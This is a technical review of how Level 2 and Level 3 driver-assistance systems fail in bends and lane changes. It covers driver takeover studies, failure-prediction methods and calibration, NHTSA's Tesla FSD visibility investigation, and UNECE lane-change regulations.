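In *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, Witt, Raisch and colleagues at BMW tested 20 drivers on a highway in Phoenix, Arizona. Eight of them regularly used driver assistance. Participants drove hands-free at roughly 65 to 70 mph while a trained safety driver sat in the passenger seat with a second set of pedals. The safety driver triggered two drifts towards the right-hand shoulder, the first with an urgent takeover request and the second with no warning.

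The researchers had usable video of 18 drivers, who responded between 0.42 s and 1.44 s after the sideways movement began. Responses were significantly faster with the warning. Everyone faced the drift with a warning first, so practice should have helped them with the drift without one, and the warning may have made more difference than the comparison suggests.

Witt and colleagues judged both drifts controllable because nobody swerved or crashed, but several cars crossed the lane marking with one wheel, and the safety driver sometimes had to steady the car after a strong reaction. The safety driver triggered the drifts only when the participant was attentive and no other vehicle was nearby. Even under these conditions, the slowest response would have been too late in every row of the table above. The study is evidence that an attentive driver can handle a sudden drift beside an empty shoulder,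 but a two-lane rural bend may have oncoming traffic or a ditch where the Phoenix test had spare tarmac.

Hussain, Large and Harvey (2025), in *Do Hands-On or Hands-Off Drivers Perform Better During a Level-2 Silent Failure?*, found that drivers took much longer to respond. Those with their hands on the wheel first steered after 3.7 s on average, compared with 8.5 s for those with their hands off. All the hands-on drivers steered before the car crossed the lane boundary, so the drift must have been much gentler than in the example bend. That would partly explain the slow responses, given what Mole and colleagues found. They also report that *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns* (Louw, Kuo and Romano, 2019) found slower and more variable responses to silent failures on straight roads than in curves. But a gentle drift does not explain the gap of nearly 5 s between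 the two groups, which suggests that driving hands-free delays steering when the system gives no warning.

One experiment did not clearly show that drivers take over more slowly without an alert. McDonald, Sarkar and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Driver Behavior during Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures*, tested 64 drivers, each in a simulated line of three vehicles travelling at 65 mph, one second apart. Each driver did four drives. In two of them the vehicle ahead braked, and in the other two it changed lanes to reveal a stalled car. Only half of the drivers received an alert. The typical takeover time was longer without an alert in every condition, but the difference was not statistically significant.

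This result provides little evidence about bends. The road was straight, and the braking vehicles and stalled cars were visible warnings, whereas in a bend the car's own path may be the driver's only warning. The researchers also told participants to keep their hands on the wheel and stay focused, and they call their findings a "best case scenario" for silent failures. They excluded 11 of the 256 drives from the analysis because those drives ended in crashes. That is understandable when fitting a model of takeover times, but it removes some of the worst outcomes, which matter most for safety.

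### When the dashboard shows nothing wrong

Silent failures would matter less if they were rare in production cars. In *Silence Is Not Assurance*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) examined one form, in which the dashboard shows that the system detects the lane markings when it is probably detecting them poorly. They used 39,800 seconds of driving in 13 Toyota (including Lexus), Hyundai and Honda models. They compared each car's displayed status with the driver's steering and with the confidence of openpilot's vision software, which viewed the same road through a separate camera. Since any of the three could be wrong, they used a statistical model to infer from how well the three agreed when the markings were hard to see.

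The displays reported a loss of the markings in only 47% of the seconds that the model classed as degraded. In half of the periods when openpilot's confidence stayed low for at least two seconds, the display never changed. The share was 50% for Toyota and 54% for Hyundai, but only 10% for the one Honda model. When a display did change, it usually changed immediately, so missing reports were more common than late ones. Across all the cars, sharper curves lowered openpilot's confidence but did not make a report more likely.

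In 78% of the silent seconds, the driver was already steering. In the rest, the car's sideways position varied about 60% more over the next three seconds than when both the display and openpilot indicated that the lane was visible. The recordings come from a collection of difficult driving, so these failures are less common on an ordinary trip. The study also covers only lane markings. A display could correctly show that the camera detects the lane while the steering motor is running out of torque.

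An audible warning can help if it comes early enough. In the simulator experiments reported in *Quantifying Drivers' Responses to Failures of Semi-autonomous Vehicle Systems*, Shen (2016) found that drivers using Level 2 assistance handled lane-keeping failures worse than people driving manually. A warning 1.48 s before the predicted lane departure, almost twice the longest warning time Li and colleagues measured on the track, improved their responses. Shen cautions that such warnings do not solve the underlying problem that the driver has stopped taking part in the steering.

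A warning also requires the car to detect the problem. According to *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), few researchers have tested remedies for silent failures, but projecting the car's planned path onto the windscreen has improved drivers' responses. This could work even when the software has not detected its mistake, because the driver can see that the projected path leaves the road.

### openpilot's limit on wrong steering

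Designers also have to protect drivers from a system that steers the wrong way. The *Safety* page of the openpilot documentation requires that the car not change course too quickly for the driver to react. Citing an ISO standard for lane-keeping systems, it sets a limit at which maximum steering takes 0.9 s to move the car 1 m sideways. At constant lateral acceleration, that corresponds to 2 × 1 / 0.9², or about 2.5 m/s².

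This is also what the 250 m bend requires at 90 km/h, so a system with exactly this limit would have no steering margin there. On a straight road, the worst steering command that the limit allows would move the car 0.9 m sideways in about 0.85 s. Losing the steering altogether in the example bend has the same effect, so a driver who is too slow to correct one failure will also be too slow to correct the other.

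If a system does nothing in mid-bend, the car runs straight on, which is safe only if the driver is ready to steer within about half a second. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, a blog post by openpilot's developer, comma.ai, asserts that in a Level 2 system "doing nothing is always a safe option". That principle makes sense for software faults, because a system that stops acting cannot counteract the driver's inputs, and it fits the legal position that the driver is in charge throughout.

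Raising the limit to 4 m/s² would let the system take the 250 m bend at up to 114 km/h instead of 90 km/h, but a wrong command could then move the car 1 m sideways in about 0.7 s. A low limit protects drivers from such errors, and it is easier to justify if the car can identify beforehand which bends the limit will stop it from completing.

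## Forecasting that a bend cannot be finished

A car's software has two ways to predict a failure in a bend. It can calculate whether the bend will require more than the steering can supply, or it can compare the road ahead with places where the system has failed before. The calculation is a simple subtraction that gives the steering margin, but reliable numbers are hard to get while the car is still on the straight.

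### Measuring the curve ahead

The software first needs the radius of the bend, from a map or a camera. A digital map stores a road as a row of points. Take two points on the bend a distance c apart, and let s be how far the road between them bulges away from the straight line joining them. For a gentle curve, the radius is

R ≈ c² / (8s)

On the 250 m bend, points 40 m apart give a bulge of 0.8 m. An error of up to 10 cm in that bulge would put the calculated radius anywhere from 222 m to 286 m. Points 80 m apart give a bulge of 3.2 m, and the same error would put the radius between 242 m and 258 m. But wider spacing averages over more road, so it can hide a short stretch where the bend tightens.

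A map can show a bend long before the car reaches it, but the map may be out of date, and it helps only if the car can locate itself on the right road. A motorway and its exit can run side by side for 100 m and then curve very differently.

A camera measures the road as it is today, but only at short range. From 60 m before the bend, a camera that can follow the markings for 80 m sees only the first 20 m of the curve. Over that distance, a 250 m bend departs from a straight line by 0.8 m and a 200 m bend by 1.0 m. To tell the two bends apart, the software has to detect that 20 cm difference from 80 m away. The estimate improves as the car approaches, but there is less time to act on it. It therefore makes sense to base the early forecast on the map and use the camera to correct it.

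The next number is the speed at which the car will enter the bend, which may differ from its present speed if traffic ahead is slower or the cruise control is due to brake. Small errors matter because a car that enters at 92 km/h instead of 90 needs 2.6 m/s² of lateral acceleration instead of 2.5.

The software can then calculate the demand at each point along the bend, allowing for the tilt of the road, and subtract it from the system's limit to get the margin. The smallest margin determines whether the system can finish the bend. The software also has to check that the steering motor can build up torque quickly enough at the entrance.

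### From a margin to a probability

With a limit of 3 m/s², the car has a margin of 0.5 m/s² at 90 km/h, so it should be forecast to finish the bend if every number is exact. Otherwise, the useful output is a probability of finishing.

Suppose that only the radius is uncertain and that the map's errors are normally distributed. The map gives 250 m with a standard deviation of 25 m, so the true radius is between 225 m and 275 m in about two-thirds of such cases. At 90 km/h (25 m/s), the tightest bend the system can follow has a radius of 25² / 3, or 208 m, which is 1.67 standard deviations below the map's estimate. The true radius is larger than 208 m about 95% of the time, and in the remaining 5% the car runs wide.

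The system's limit also varies with conditions, so the last column of the table gives it a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s². These uncertainties are illustrative and do not describe a particular map or car.

| Speed in the bend | Tightest radius at 3 m/s² | Chance of finishing, radius uncertain | Chance of finishing, radius and limit uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 km/h | 208 m | 95% | 88% |
| 85 km/h | 186 m | 99.5% | 97% |
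| 80 km/h | 165 m | 99.97% | 99.6% |

With both uncertainties included, slowing from 90 to 80 km/h reduces the risk of failure from about one in eight to less than one in 200. A margin that looks comfortable when these uncertainties are ignored can therefore leave a substantial risk of failure.

Uncertainty matters mainly near the system's limit. A system that can supply only 1.3 m/s² of lateral acceleration needs a radius of at least 481 m at 90 km/h. No ordinary map error is that large for a bend mapped at 250 m, so the software can confidently refuse the bend even if its map is poor. At 65 km/h, the same system would have about an even chance of completing the bend, and a better map would help the software decide.

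The 99.97% in the table may be unreliable because it depends on the far tail of the bell curve, where real errors rarely follow the formula. If one map entry in 500 is wrong, perhaps because it belongs to the slip road, the chance of finishing cannot be known to exceed about 99.8%, however precise the other 499 are.

The camera must also keep the lane in view. If it has a 98% chance of doing so all the way round the bend, the overall chance of finishing at 90 km/h falls from 88% to about 86%. Multiplying the two figures is valid only if the 88% assumes that the lane stays visible, and if the conditions that hide the markings do not also reduce grip. Heavy rain does both, so the software can instead draw thousands of random combinations of radius, speed, grip and visibility, with rain affecting several of them at once, and count the share in which the car gets round.

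### A Kalman filter that predicts lane departure

This calculation makes a single comparison between what the bend requires and what the car can deliver. A more detailed method simulates the car's path over the next few seconds, including the steering corrections the system will make. Li, Lin and Liu built such a predictor at Zhejiang University and tested it on a real car (*Lane Departure Prediction Based on Closed-Loop Vehicle Dynamics*, 2021).

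The method starts with a Kalman filter, a standard way to estimate something from noisy measurements. At each instant, the filter predicts the car's position from a model of its motion, then corrects the prediction with the latest sensor readings, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. It also tracks how uncertain the resulting estimate is.

In the road tests, the inputs were the car's position, velocity, heading and rate of rotation from a high-precision navigation unit, along with its wheel speeds and steering angle. The predictor also needs the position of the lane's edges and the rule by which the lane-keeping software chooses its steering angle. From there, it works forward in small steps of Δt:

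x(next) = x(now) + Δt · f(x(now), u(now))

Here x is the state of the car (its position, heading, sideways speed and rotation), u is the steering angle, and f is the model of how the car moves. The important part is u. A simpler predictor would hold the steering constant, but this one recalculates it at every step from the same rule that the real controller uses:

u = u₀ − K · e

The first term, u₀, is the steering that the curve itself requires. The second is a correction proportional to e, the car's predicted error in position and heading, and K sets how strong the correction is. If the car is drifting left, the prediction therefore includes the controller steering it back.

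The takeover rule uses a rectangle slightly larger than the car. For each corner, the predictor estimates the distance d to the nearest lane line and the standard deviation σ of that estimate. It calls for a takeover if

d − 3σ < 0

at any step. A range of three standard deviations on either side of the estimate should contain the true distance 99.73% of the time. Suppose that the front left corner is due to pass 30 cm from the line. With a standard deviation of 8 cm, the low end of the range is 6 cm inside the lane and the car carries on. With a standard deviation of 12 cm, the low end is 6 cm outside and the driver gets a request, although the expected path is the same. The rule is cautious, because only errors towards the line matter and at the threshold these have a probability of about 0.13%.

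Li, Lin and Liu compared their method with a simpler predictor that assumes the car will keep turning at its present rate. In 500 simulated runs at 30 km/h, a disturbance pushed the car to the left and the lane-keeping controller then brought it back. For forecasts up to two seconds ahead, the simpler predictor's position error was as much as 1.5 m, and it often predicted lane departures that did not happen. Their method's forecasts were much closer, and its few false alarms came early in the recovery, when the car was still very near the line.

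In the road tests, a driver steered off centre at 15, 20, 25, 40 and 50 km/h and then switched the controller on. The predictor used horizons of two and four seconds. The simpler method forecast in every case that the car would leave its lane within 1.0 to 2.5 s, while the new method correctly forecast that it would stay.

That is good evidence that knowing the controller's rule prevents false refusals, but it is not evidence about missed ones. The car stayed in its lane in every road test and the simulations included only successful recoveries, so a predictor that always forecast success would have done just as well.

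Another limitation is that the largest heading error grew with speed, from about 0.03 radians at 15 km/h to 0.07 radians (4 degrees) at 50 km/h. A 4-degree error lasting one second at 50 km/h would misplace the car by about 1 m. All the test lanes were straight, and the speed in the example bend is nearly twice the highest test speed.

The published version would probably also miss the failure in the 250 m bend. It does not model errors in the steering hardware, so the simulated steering always reaches the commanded angle. If the real motor reaches its torque cap, the predictor will still show the car returning to the centre of the lane. Limiting u to what the motor can deliver would fix this, and is simple to program if the manufacturer knows the cap. With that change, the method could detect a shortfall before the bend if it had the curvature from a map, since four seconds ahead is 100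 m at 90 km/h.

### Learning from past failures

A calculation can include only the limits written into it. García and colleagues never established why their BMW failed on curves with a radius below 170 m. A predictor trained on that car's failures could have learned to predict failure on such curves even though the cause was unknown.

Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, describe their method as the first attempt to predict the failures of an automated driving model. They divided about 150,000 short sequences of driving in Switzerland into three equal sets. Each sequence included video from a forward-facing camera and a record of speed and steering.

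They used the first set to train a neural network to output the speed and steering angle that the human driver had chosen. They then ran this network on the second set and marked each moment when its output differed from the human's by more than a threshold. They used those marks as labels to train a second network to predict whether such a difference would occur at any time in the next two seconds. They tested both networks on the third set. It matters that the first two sets were separate because a network performs unusually well on the data it was trained on, so the first network's errors there would have been too few and too small to be of much use in training the second.

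A "failure" here thus means that the network's steering or speed output differed from a human driver's by more than a set threshold. The network never steered a car, and no car left its lane. Hecker and colleagues used three thresholds, from 5 degrees at the steering wheel or 2 km/h up to 10 degrees or 5 km/h. An ordinary car needs very roughly 20 degrees at the steering wheel to follow the 250 m bend at 90 km/h. A network that supplied only slightly more than half of that would run wide but could still count as safe under the loosest threshold. Conversely, the network often "failed" at junctions, partly because it had no information about which way the driver intended to turn.

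The researchers ranked the scenes by predicted risk, imagined handing the riskiest ones to a human, and compared this with handing over at regular intervals. With the loosest threshold and a human driving 25% of the time, they report a safety gain of 154% over regular handovers. They do not state the formula, but their largest gains make sense only if they compared the failures that remained. On that reading, about 30% of the failures remained, compared with 75% under regular handovers. The strictest threshold gave a gain of only 19%, which would leave about 63% of the failures. The researchers suspect that small irregularities in human driving obscured the signal at that threshold.

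Handing back a quarter of the driving is a lot. If the human drives only 10% of the time, the same reading suggests that about 59% of the failures would remain, even under the loosest threshold. The predictor clearly detected a real pattern, and sharp corners were among the places where the driving network failed most. But a car at 90 km/h travels only 50 m in two seconds, and the predictor's output did not include a reason. Hecker and colleagues suggest that a short explanation, such as the road getting too narrow, would make an alert less confusing.

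### The Munich predictor and its accuracy

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich, working with BMW, developed a predictor that gives much earlier warning. According to NVIDIA's *German Researchers Develop Early Warning AI for Self-Driving Systems*, it gave seven seconds' notice of situations that BMW's development cars could not handle alone, with an accuracy of over 85%. A car at 90 km/h travels 175 m in seven seconds, so the warning would come well before the bend.

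The system learned from 2,500 real traffic situations. Its inputs included speed, steering angle, visibility, weather and road condition. It looked for patterns resembling earlier situations in which the automated driving had failed, and ignored the driving software's assessment of its own performance. Eckehard Steinbach, who holds the chair of media technology at the university, saw this as the main advantage, because the system could detect critical situations that the driving software did not recognise as such.

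Accuracy normally means the share of all cases that a predictor classifies correctly, so it does not distinguish false alarms from missed failures. In 100 test situations, half of which end in failure, a predictor with 85% accuracy might catch all 50 failures but raise 15 false alarms, or raise no false alarms but miss 15 failures. The false alarms would annoy drivers, while the missed failures would leave some of them in mid-bend with no warning.

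NVIDIA does not report the balance between these errors or the proportion of test situations that ended in failure. It is also unclear whether the 85% applies to warnings a full seven seconds ahead or to the whole period before the event. The claimed improvement of more than 15% over earlier methods could be in percentage points or relative to the earlier score. The result makes a seven-second forecast plausible, but it does not give designers a rate of missed or false refusals to use for the 250 m bend.

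A predictor that learns from test drives usually treats a disengagement, where the human driver takes over, as a sign of failure. But careful test drivers take over before anything goes wrong, so nobody finds out whether the car would have finished the manoeuvre. The predictor therefore learns partly when the car fails and partly when test drivers become nervous. If they tend to take over in tight bends that the car could have managed, the predictor will learn to forecast failure there and the car will decline those bends.

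### Calculation and learning compared

The calculation is useful because an engineer can check it. If the car refuses the 250 m bend at 90 km/h, the record will show the radius, speed and limit that led to the refusal, and anyone can see which was wrong. If the manufacturer raises the torque cap, only one number has to change for the forecast to remain valid. The calculation also works on a bend that no car of that type has driven.

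A formula that compares lateral acceleration cannot predict a failure caused by something it leaves out, such as the drift that Wang and colleagues recorded in a Hyundai where another lane merged. A learned predictor might predict such a drift if its training records contained enough merges.

Learned predictors rely on future failures resembling past ones, but a software update can change where the car fails. An update may fix failures at merges and introduce new ones at crests, and a predictor trained on the old records would then lead the car to refuse the wrong roads. Hecker and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of difficulty is specific to one driving model. A fair test of a learned predictor would therefore use failures of the current software on roads absent from the training data.

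The simplest way to combine the two methods is to refuse a bend if either one forecasts failure. The calculation then covers known limits even where there are no earlier failures to learn from, and the learned predictor catches some of the failures that nobody has explained. However, the car also makes the false refusals of both methods. If only one method is used for bends, the calculation is the better choice, because steering strength can be measured, and learning it from examples would require many cars to run wide first.

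### Monitors that run while the car drives

No formula as simple as v² / R describes the state of the camera. Manufacturers instead use runtime monitors, programs that check the driving software for signs that its output has become unreliable.

One approach uses the confidence score that a vision network assigns to each lane line. Another, known as dropout, runs the network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers differ, on the theory that they differ less when the network's uncertainty is low. Hecker and colleagues found that dropout predicted failures less well than their trained predictor. A third approach compares two independent estimates, as Yang and colleagues did with the lane displays of production cars and openpilot's output for the same road.

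All three mainly describe the present. A high confidence score on the straight is weak evidence about a bend whose markings disappear over a crest. To forecast a failure, the car would have to measure confidence separately for the most distant stretch of visible road, or have a record from earlier journeys that the markings there are poor.

Some production cars already have trained monitors for visibility. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, names two, the Legacy Vision Failsafe and the Vision Failsafe Ranker. The regulator asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust each was trained on and what threshold triggers it. It also requests each monitor's counts of correct alarms, false alarms, misses and correct non-alarms, which an accuracy figure alone would not show.

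### Calibration

A forecast is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcome happens. If the software gives the car a 95% chance of finishing each of many bends, the car should finish about 95% of them. Engineers check this by grouping many forecasts with similar probabilities and counting how many bends the car finished in each group. If the car fails to finish 120 of 1,000 bends rated at 95%, instead of the expected 50, the forecast is overconfident.

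Calibration matters because the vehicle uses the forecast probability of failure to decide whether to refuse a bend. A designer who accepts a 1% risk needs the vehicle to fail on about 1% of the bends given that forecast. Where to set the limit is a separate question, which depends on how bad it is to attempt a bend the vehicle cannot finish and how bad it is to refuse one it could.

A forecast can rank bends correctly by difficulty and still be badly calibrated. Hecker and colleagues tested only the ranking. They found more failures in the scenes with the highest scores, which is enough for choosing the riskiest tenth of a journey but not for deciding whether a particular bend is safe. Conversely, if a car finishes 99% of all bends, software that gives every bend a 99% chance is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it doesn't distinguish hard bends from easy ones.

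Li, Lin and Liu checked something close to calibration. In their simulations, the uncertainty that the predictor calculated for the position of the front left corner agreed well with the actual size of its errors. This supports the mathematics, but the simulated sensor noise was exactly the kind that a Kalman filter is designed for, and noise from real sensors fits that design less well.

Forecasts that are well calibrated on average can also be poorly calibrated in the conditions that matter most. Suppose the software forecasts a 95% chance of finishing each of 1,000 bends, 900 in clear weather and 100 in low sun. The car finishes 97% of the first group and 77% of the second. That makes 950 bends overall, exactly as forecast, but in low sun the car fails more than four times as often as predicted. Engineers can correct this if they know to separate the low-sun bends from the rest and have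 enough data on both. On the road, the software also has to recognise low sun using the camera that the sun is dazzling.

### Tesla's degradation detection

An American investigation of Tesla concerns this last problem. Full Self-Driving (FSD) is, despite its name, a driver-assistance system. In mid-2021, Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It added a *degradation detection system*, which is supposed to detect when camera visibility becomes too poor and alert the driver.

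NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) summarises the first stage of the investigation, which ran from October 2024 to March 2026. The regulator identified nine crashes, one fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes it reviewed, the system either failed to detect that visibility was poor or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

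Tesla started work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. When NHTSA closed the first stage of its investigation, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

These were collisions with things in the road, and the reports do not describe a car reaching its steering limit in a bend. They are relevant to bends because a lane-centring camera has the same weakness. Glare can hide a vehicle or a lane marking so that the image seems to show empty road. Software that judges visibility from the same image may not detect the problem, so even a very different program is not an independent check if it uses the same camera.

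A radar or a map could provide independent evidence. In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for everything connected with an internal document entitled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. Tesla has instead changed how it processes the camera's raw signal, and said in April 2025 that this eliminates the degradation caused by glare. NHTSA also asks in the letter for the test results behind that claim.

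In the letter, NHTSA also asks how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, how soon the driver then gets an alert, and how long after the alert the system disengages. An accurate detector can still be useless if recognition uses up the available time. Another question is about a 2024 change to the alert for degraded visibility, which turned from red to yellow and lost its chime. That change would make the alert easier for the driver to miss, even when detection is timely.

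NHTSA also asks what Tesla did to reduce false detections and the needless braking they cause, and whether those changes led the system to miss more cases of poor visibility. The question concerns the trade-off between false and missed refusals in a car already on sale. Tesla's answer was due with its other answers on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA gave the company until 23 September to compile its supporting studies.

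The nine crashes show that a car can have a system for detecting when its view is impaired and still give the driver no useful warning in ordinary conditions such as glare or dust. They do not show how often the system works, because a timely alert that prevented a crash would have left no report. The count may also be too low, since Tesla described gaps in its data that prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently.

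On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation from a preliminary evaluation to Engineering Analysis 26002, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles and adds six more recent incidents. If the analysis finds a safety defect and Tesla does not issue a recall, a panel would consider whether to force one, according to Marquette's *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode* (2026). The investigation has not yet found such a defect, and Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described it as active in October.

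Software can predict some poor visibility without using the camera. It can calculate the sun's position from the date, the time and the car's location, and a map gives the road's direction after the bend. While the car is still on the straight, the software could therefore work out that the camera will face a low sun halfway round, and lower its estimate of the probability of finishing the bend. Fog and dust cannot be predicted this way, so for those the car needs another sensor, a report from a vehicle ahead, or a driver who is watching the road.

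## Lane changes: refusing, aborting or finishing

Most lane changes are optional. A car behind a slow lorry can stay there, and following the lorry for 10 km at 80 km/h instead of driving at 100 km/h adds a minute and a half to the journey. A system that predicts it may not be able to complete a lane change can therefore usually stay in its lane without handing control back to the driver.

It is harder to forecast whether the car can complete a lane change than whether it can take a bend, because a lane change depends on other drivers. A driver in the next lane can speed up and close the gap while the car is moving into it.

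### The stages of a lane change

UNECE's rules for Level 2 and Level 3 cars make the same distinction between a lane change *procedure* and the *manoeuvre* within it. The procedure starts when the indicator comes on and ends when it goes off. The manoeuvre starts when a front tyre crosses the line and ends when the rear wheels are fully across.

Until it signals, the system can refuse a lane change without anyone outside the car noticing. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) allows a Level 3 car to begin a lane change only if its sensors cover the front, sides and rear, no fault limits its ability to change lanes safely, and enough space is free or soon will be.

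Once the indicator is on, other drivers may make room or close the gap. The system can still cancel before a tyre reaches the line, although a driver who braked to let the car in will have done so for nothing. Cancelling then is still a refusal, because the car has not entered the other lane.

Once a tyre has crossed the line, breaking off the lane change is an abort. The car is then partly in two lanes and needs space in one of them. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) lists an amendment, submitted to UNECE's vehicle forum in March 2023, under which a Level 3 car's data recorder logs an abort only if the manoeuvre itself had begun. A study of refusals based on those entries would miss every lane change cancelled before the car reached the line.

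### The point of no return

The *point of no return* is the moment after which finishing the lane change is safer than going back. It depends on how quickly the car can reverse its sideways movement and on the traffic in both lanes.

In this example, a car 1.8 m wide starts in the middle of a 3.6 m lane. It steers towards the next lane with a lateral acceleration of 1 m/s² until it is halfway there, then steers the other way at the same rate to straighten up. The lane change takes 3.8 s. Regulation No 157 requires Level 3 systems to aim for a lateral acceleration of no more than 1 m/s² on a straight road. The table shows what happens if the car abandons the lane change partway, still using only 1 m/s².

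| Moment of the decision to go back | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.95 s after the sideways movement begins | The tyre stops just short of the line |
| 1.3 s, as the tyre reaches the line | The car goes 0.9 m into the new lane and is out of it again after 2.7 s |
| 1.9 s, halfway across | The car reaches the middle of the new lane before it starts to return |

If the system waits until the tyre touches the line before aborting, the car cannot avoid entering the other lane. It would then need 4.0 s to settle back in its old lane, compared with 2.5 s to finish the lane change. Steering harder, at a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s², would limit the intrusion to 0.3 m and get the car out of the other lane after 0.9 s, but such a swerve could alarm its passengers and nearby drivers.

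Traffic can move the point of no return earlier or later. If the old lane is still empty and a car is approaching fast in the new one, going back may be safer even after the tyre has crossed the lane marking. If the driver behind in the old lane has already closed the gap, finishing may be safer from the moment the tyre crosses. A system that monitors only the new lane cannot distinguish between these cases.

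### The rear gap in Regulation No 79

Before it crosses, the system has to judge whether a vehicle coming up behind in the new lane has room to slow down. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018) gives a formula for lane changes that the driver starts with the indicator:

S = (v_rear − v) · t_B + (v_rear − v)² / (2a) + v · t_G

S is the minimum distance to the approaching vehicle when the manoeuvre starts, v_rear is that vehicle's speed and v is the speed of the car changing lanes. The regulation assumes that the other driver starts braking after t_B = 0.4 s, brakes at a = 3 m/s² and ends up t_G = 1 s behind the car.

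If the automated vehicle is travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) and another vehicle approaches from behind at 130 km/h (36.1 m/s), the speed difference is 8.3 m/s. The approaching vehicle gains 3.3 m before its driver brakes and another 11.6 m while braking. The one-second gap adds 27.8 m, so the minimum distance is 42.7 m. If the approaching vehicle is any closer when the automated vehicle's tyre is about to cross the line, the system must cancel the lane change.

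A reaction time of 0.4 s would be implausibly short if the lane change came without warning, but the indicator has been on for at least three seconds by then, and the car has usually been moving sideways for some of that time. The newer regulations allow 0.4 s only if the car's sensors had the full width of the approaching vehicle in view during at least one second of sideways movement before the crossing. Otherwise the figure is 1.4 s, which raises the minimum in this example to 51 m.

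Regulation No 79 also links the formula to sensor range. The manufacturer must declare how far behind the car its sensors can detect a vehicle in the next lane, and this distance must be at least 55 m. With exactly 55 m, a car may normally change lanes only above about 85 km/h, because at lower speeds a vehicle approaching at 130 km/h would need more room than the sensors cover. Each time the engine starts, the system must refuse all lane changes until it has detected a moving object beyond its declared range. It must also refuse if it detects that dirt, ice or snow has blinded a sensor.

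### A fast car from behind

The formula never uses a speed above 130 km/h for the approaching vehicle, even if the vehicle is going faster. On a German motorway without a speed limit, a driver may lawfully approach at 160 km/h. Without the cap, the formula would require a gap of 81 m, but with it the lane change can go ahead at 43 m. To avoid a collision, the other driver would then have to brake at 3.9 m/s² after a reaction time of 0.4 s, or at 7.2 m/s² after 1.4 s. Braking at 7.2 m/s² is close to the limit of grip on a dry road.

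Suppose this car comes into view just as the tyre reaches the line. If the system steers back at 1 m/s², it clears the new lane in 2.7 s, and the fast car gains 45 m in that time. If the fast car is 80 m away when it appears, the system can abort without relying on the other driver to brake, as long as the old lane is still free. If it is 40 m away, a gentle return takes too long, and the system has to either steer back harder or finish the lane change and rely on the other driver to brake.

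By the halfway point, about half a second later, clearing the lane takes 4.4 s, and the fast car gains 73 m in that time. A car 60 m behind is therefore a reason to go back if the system is at the line, but to finish if it is halfway across. The best remedy is for the system to see farther behind, so that it can refuse the lane change before it moves.

### A lane that ends

On a slip road or at roadworks, the current lane may end, and a car that refuses to change lanes must stop before it does. Braking from 100 km/h at 3 m/s² takes 129 m. If less than that remains, the car must change lanes or brake harder, so the point of no return can come before it has started to move sideways.

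A car that signals for 3 s before crossing the line travels 83 m in that time. To be able to either finish or abort the lane change when its tyre reaches the line, it must start signalling at least 212 m before the lane ends. In practice it must start somewhat earlier, because aborting would require it to steer back while braking.

Slowing down early leaves the car able to stop but makes the merge harder. If traffic in the next lane is moving at 100 km/h, the formula requires a rear gap of 28 m for a car at the same speed, 42 m for a car at 60 km/h and 140 m for a stopped car. The last figure ignores the car's own acceleration, but a stopped car still needs a gap several times larger than one already matching the traffic's speed. It is better to match that speed early and choose a gap while there is still plenty of lane. If none appears, a system that can recognise the problem should request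 a takeover while the driver still has time to choose a gap.

UNECE requires Level 2 systems to aim to detect merging lanes on motorways and to be designed to control the vehicle safely there, taking account of vehicles in the neighbouring lane. The manufacturer decides whether the system should merge, slow down or alert the driver.

### The lane-change rules in 2026

The three regulations differ most in what they expect after the car has crossed the line.

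| | No 79, 2018 text | No 171 (Level 2) | No 157 (Level 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the lane change | Driver | Driver, or system with the driver's confirmation; later version also lets the system start it alone | System |
| Lateral acceleration beyond what the road's curve requires | At most 1 m/s² | Designed to stay within 1.5 m/s² | Aims to stay within 1 m/s² |
| Assumed speed of a vehicle beyond sensor range | 130 km/h, or a lower national limit | Speed limit, up to 130 km/h | Speed limit plus 30 km/h, up to 160 km/h |
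| After the tyre crosses the line | Finish in under 5 s (cars) | Finish without undue delay | May abandon, then steer back if traffic allows |

Of Regulations No 79, 157 and 171, only No 157 has an explicit rule for returning to the original lane. The car must end up in a single lane, and if traffic stops while it is between two lanes, it should finish the lane change or return at the next opportunity. Regulation No 79 lists reasons to cancel a lane change automatically, but they apply only before the tyre reaches the line. The 2024 text of Regulation No 171 has no general rule for returning, presumably because the driver is supposed to be watching and can override the steering. Driver supervision is a weak safeguard if the gap closes within a second or two, given how slowly some drivers responded to silent failures.

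The assumed speeds also affect when a car refuses to change lanes. On an empty-looking motorway with a 130 km/h limit, a Level 3 car travelling at 100 km/h must allow for an unseen vehicle approaching at 160 km/h, and therefore needs at least 81 m of rear view. A Level 2 car needs only 43 m, assuming a 0.4 s reaction time in both cases. The longer distance makes sense at Level 3, where the driver may not be looking in the mirror.

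Both regulations in effect require the system to forecast whether the car can finish a lane change. Even after the driver confirms a lane change that a Level 2 system has proposed, the system must refuse it if something blocks the path, the reason for the change has gone, or the system would be outside its boundaries in the new lane. A Level 3 system may start a lane change only if it predicts that the space will stay free throughout, taking into account vehicles two lanes away that may be heading for the same gap. It must also aim not to start one if a takeover request is known to be due before the change is finished.

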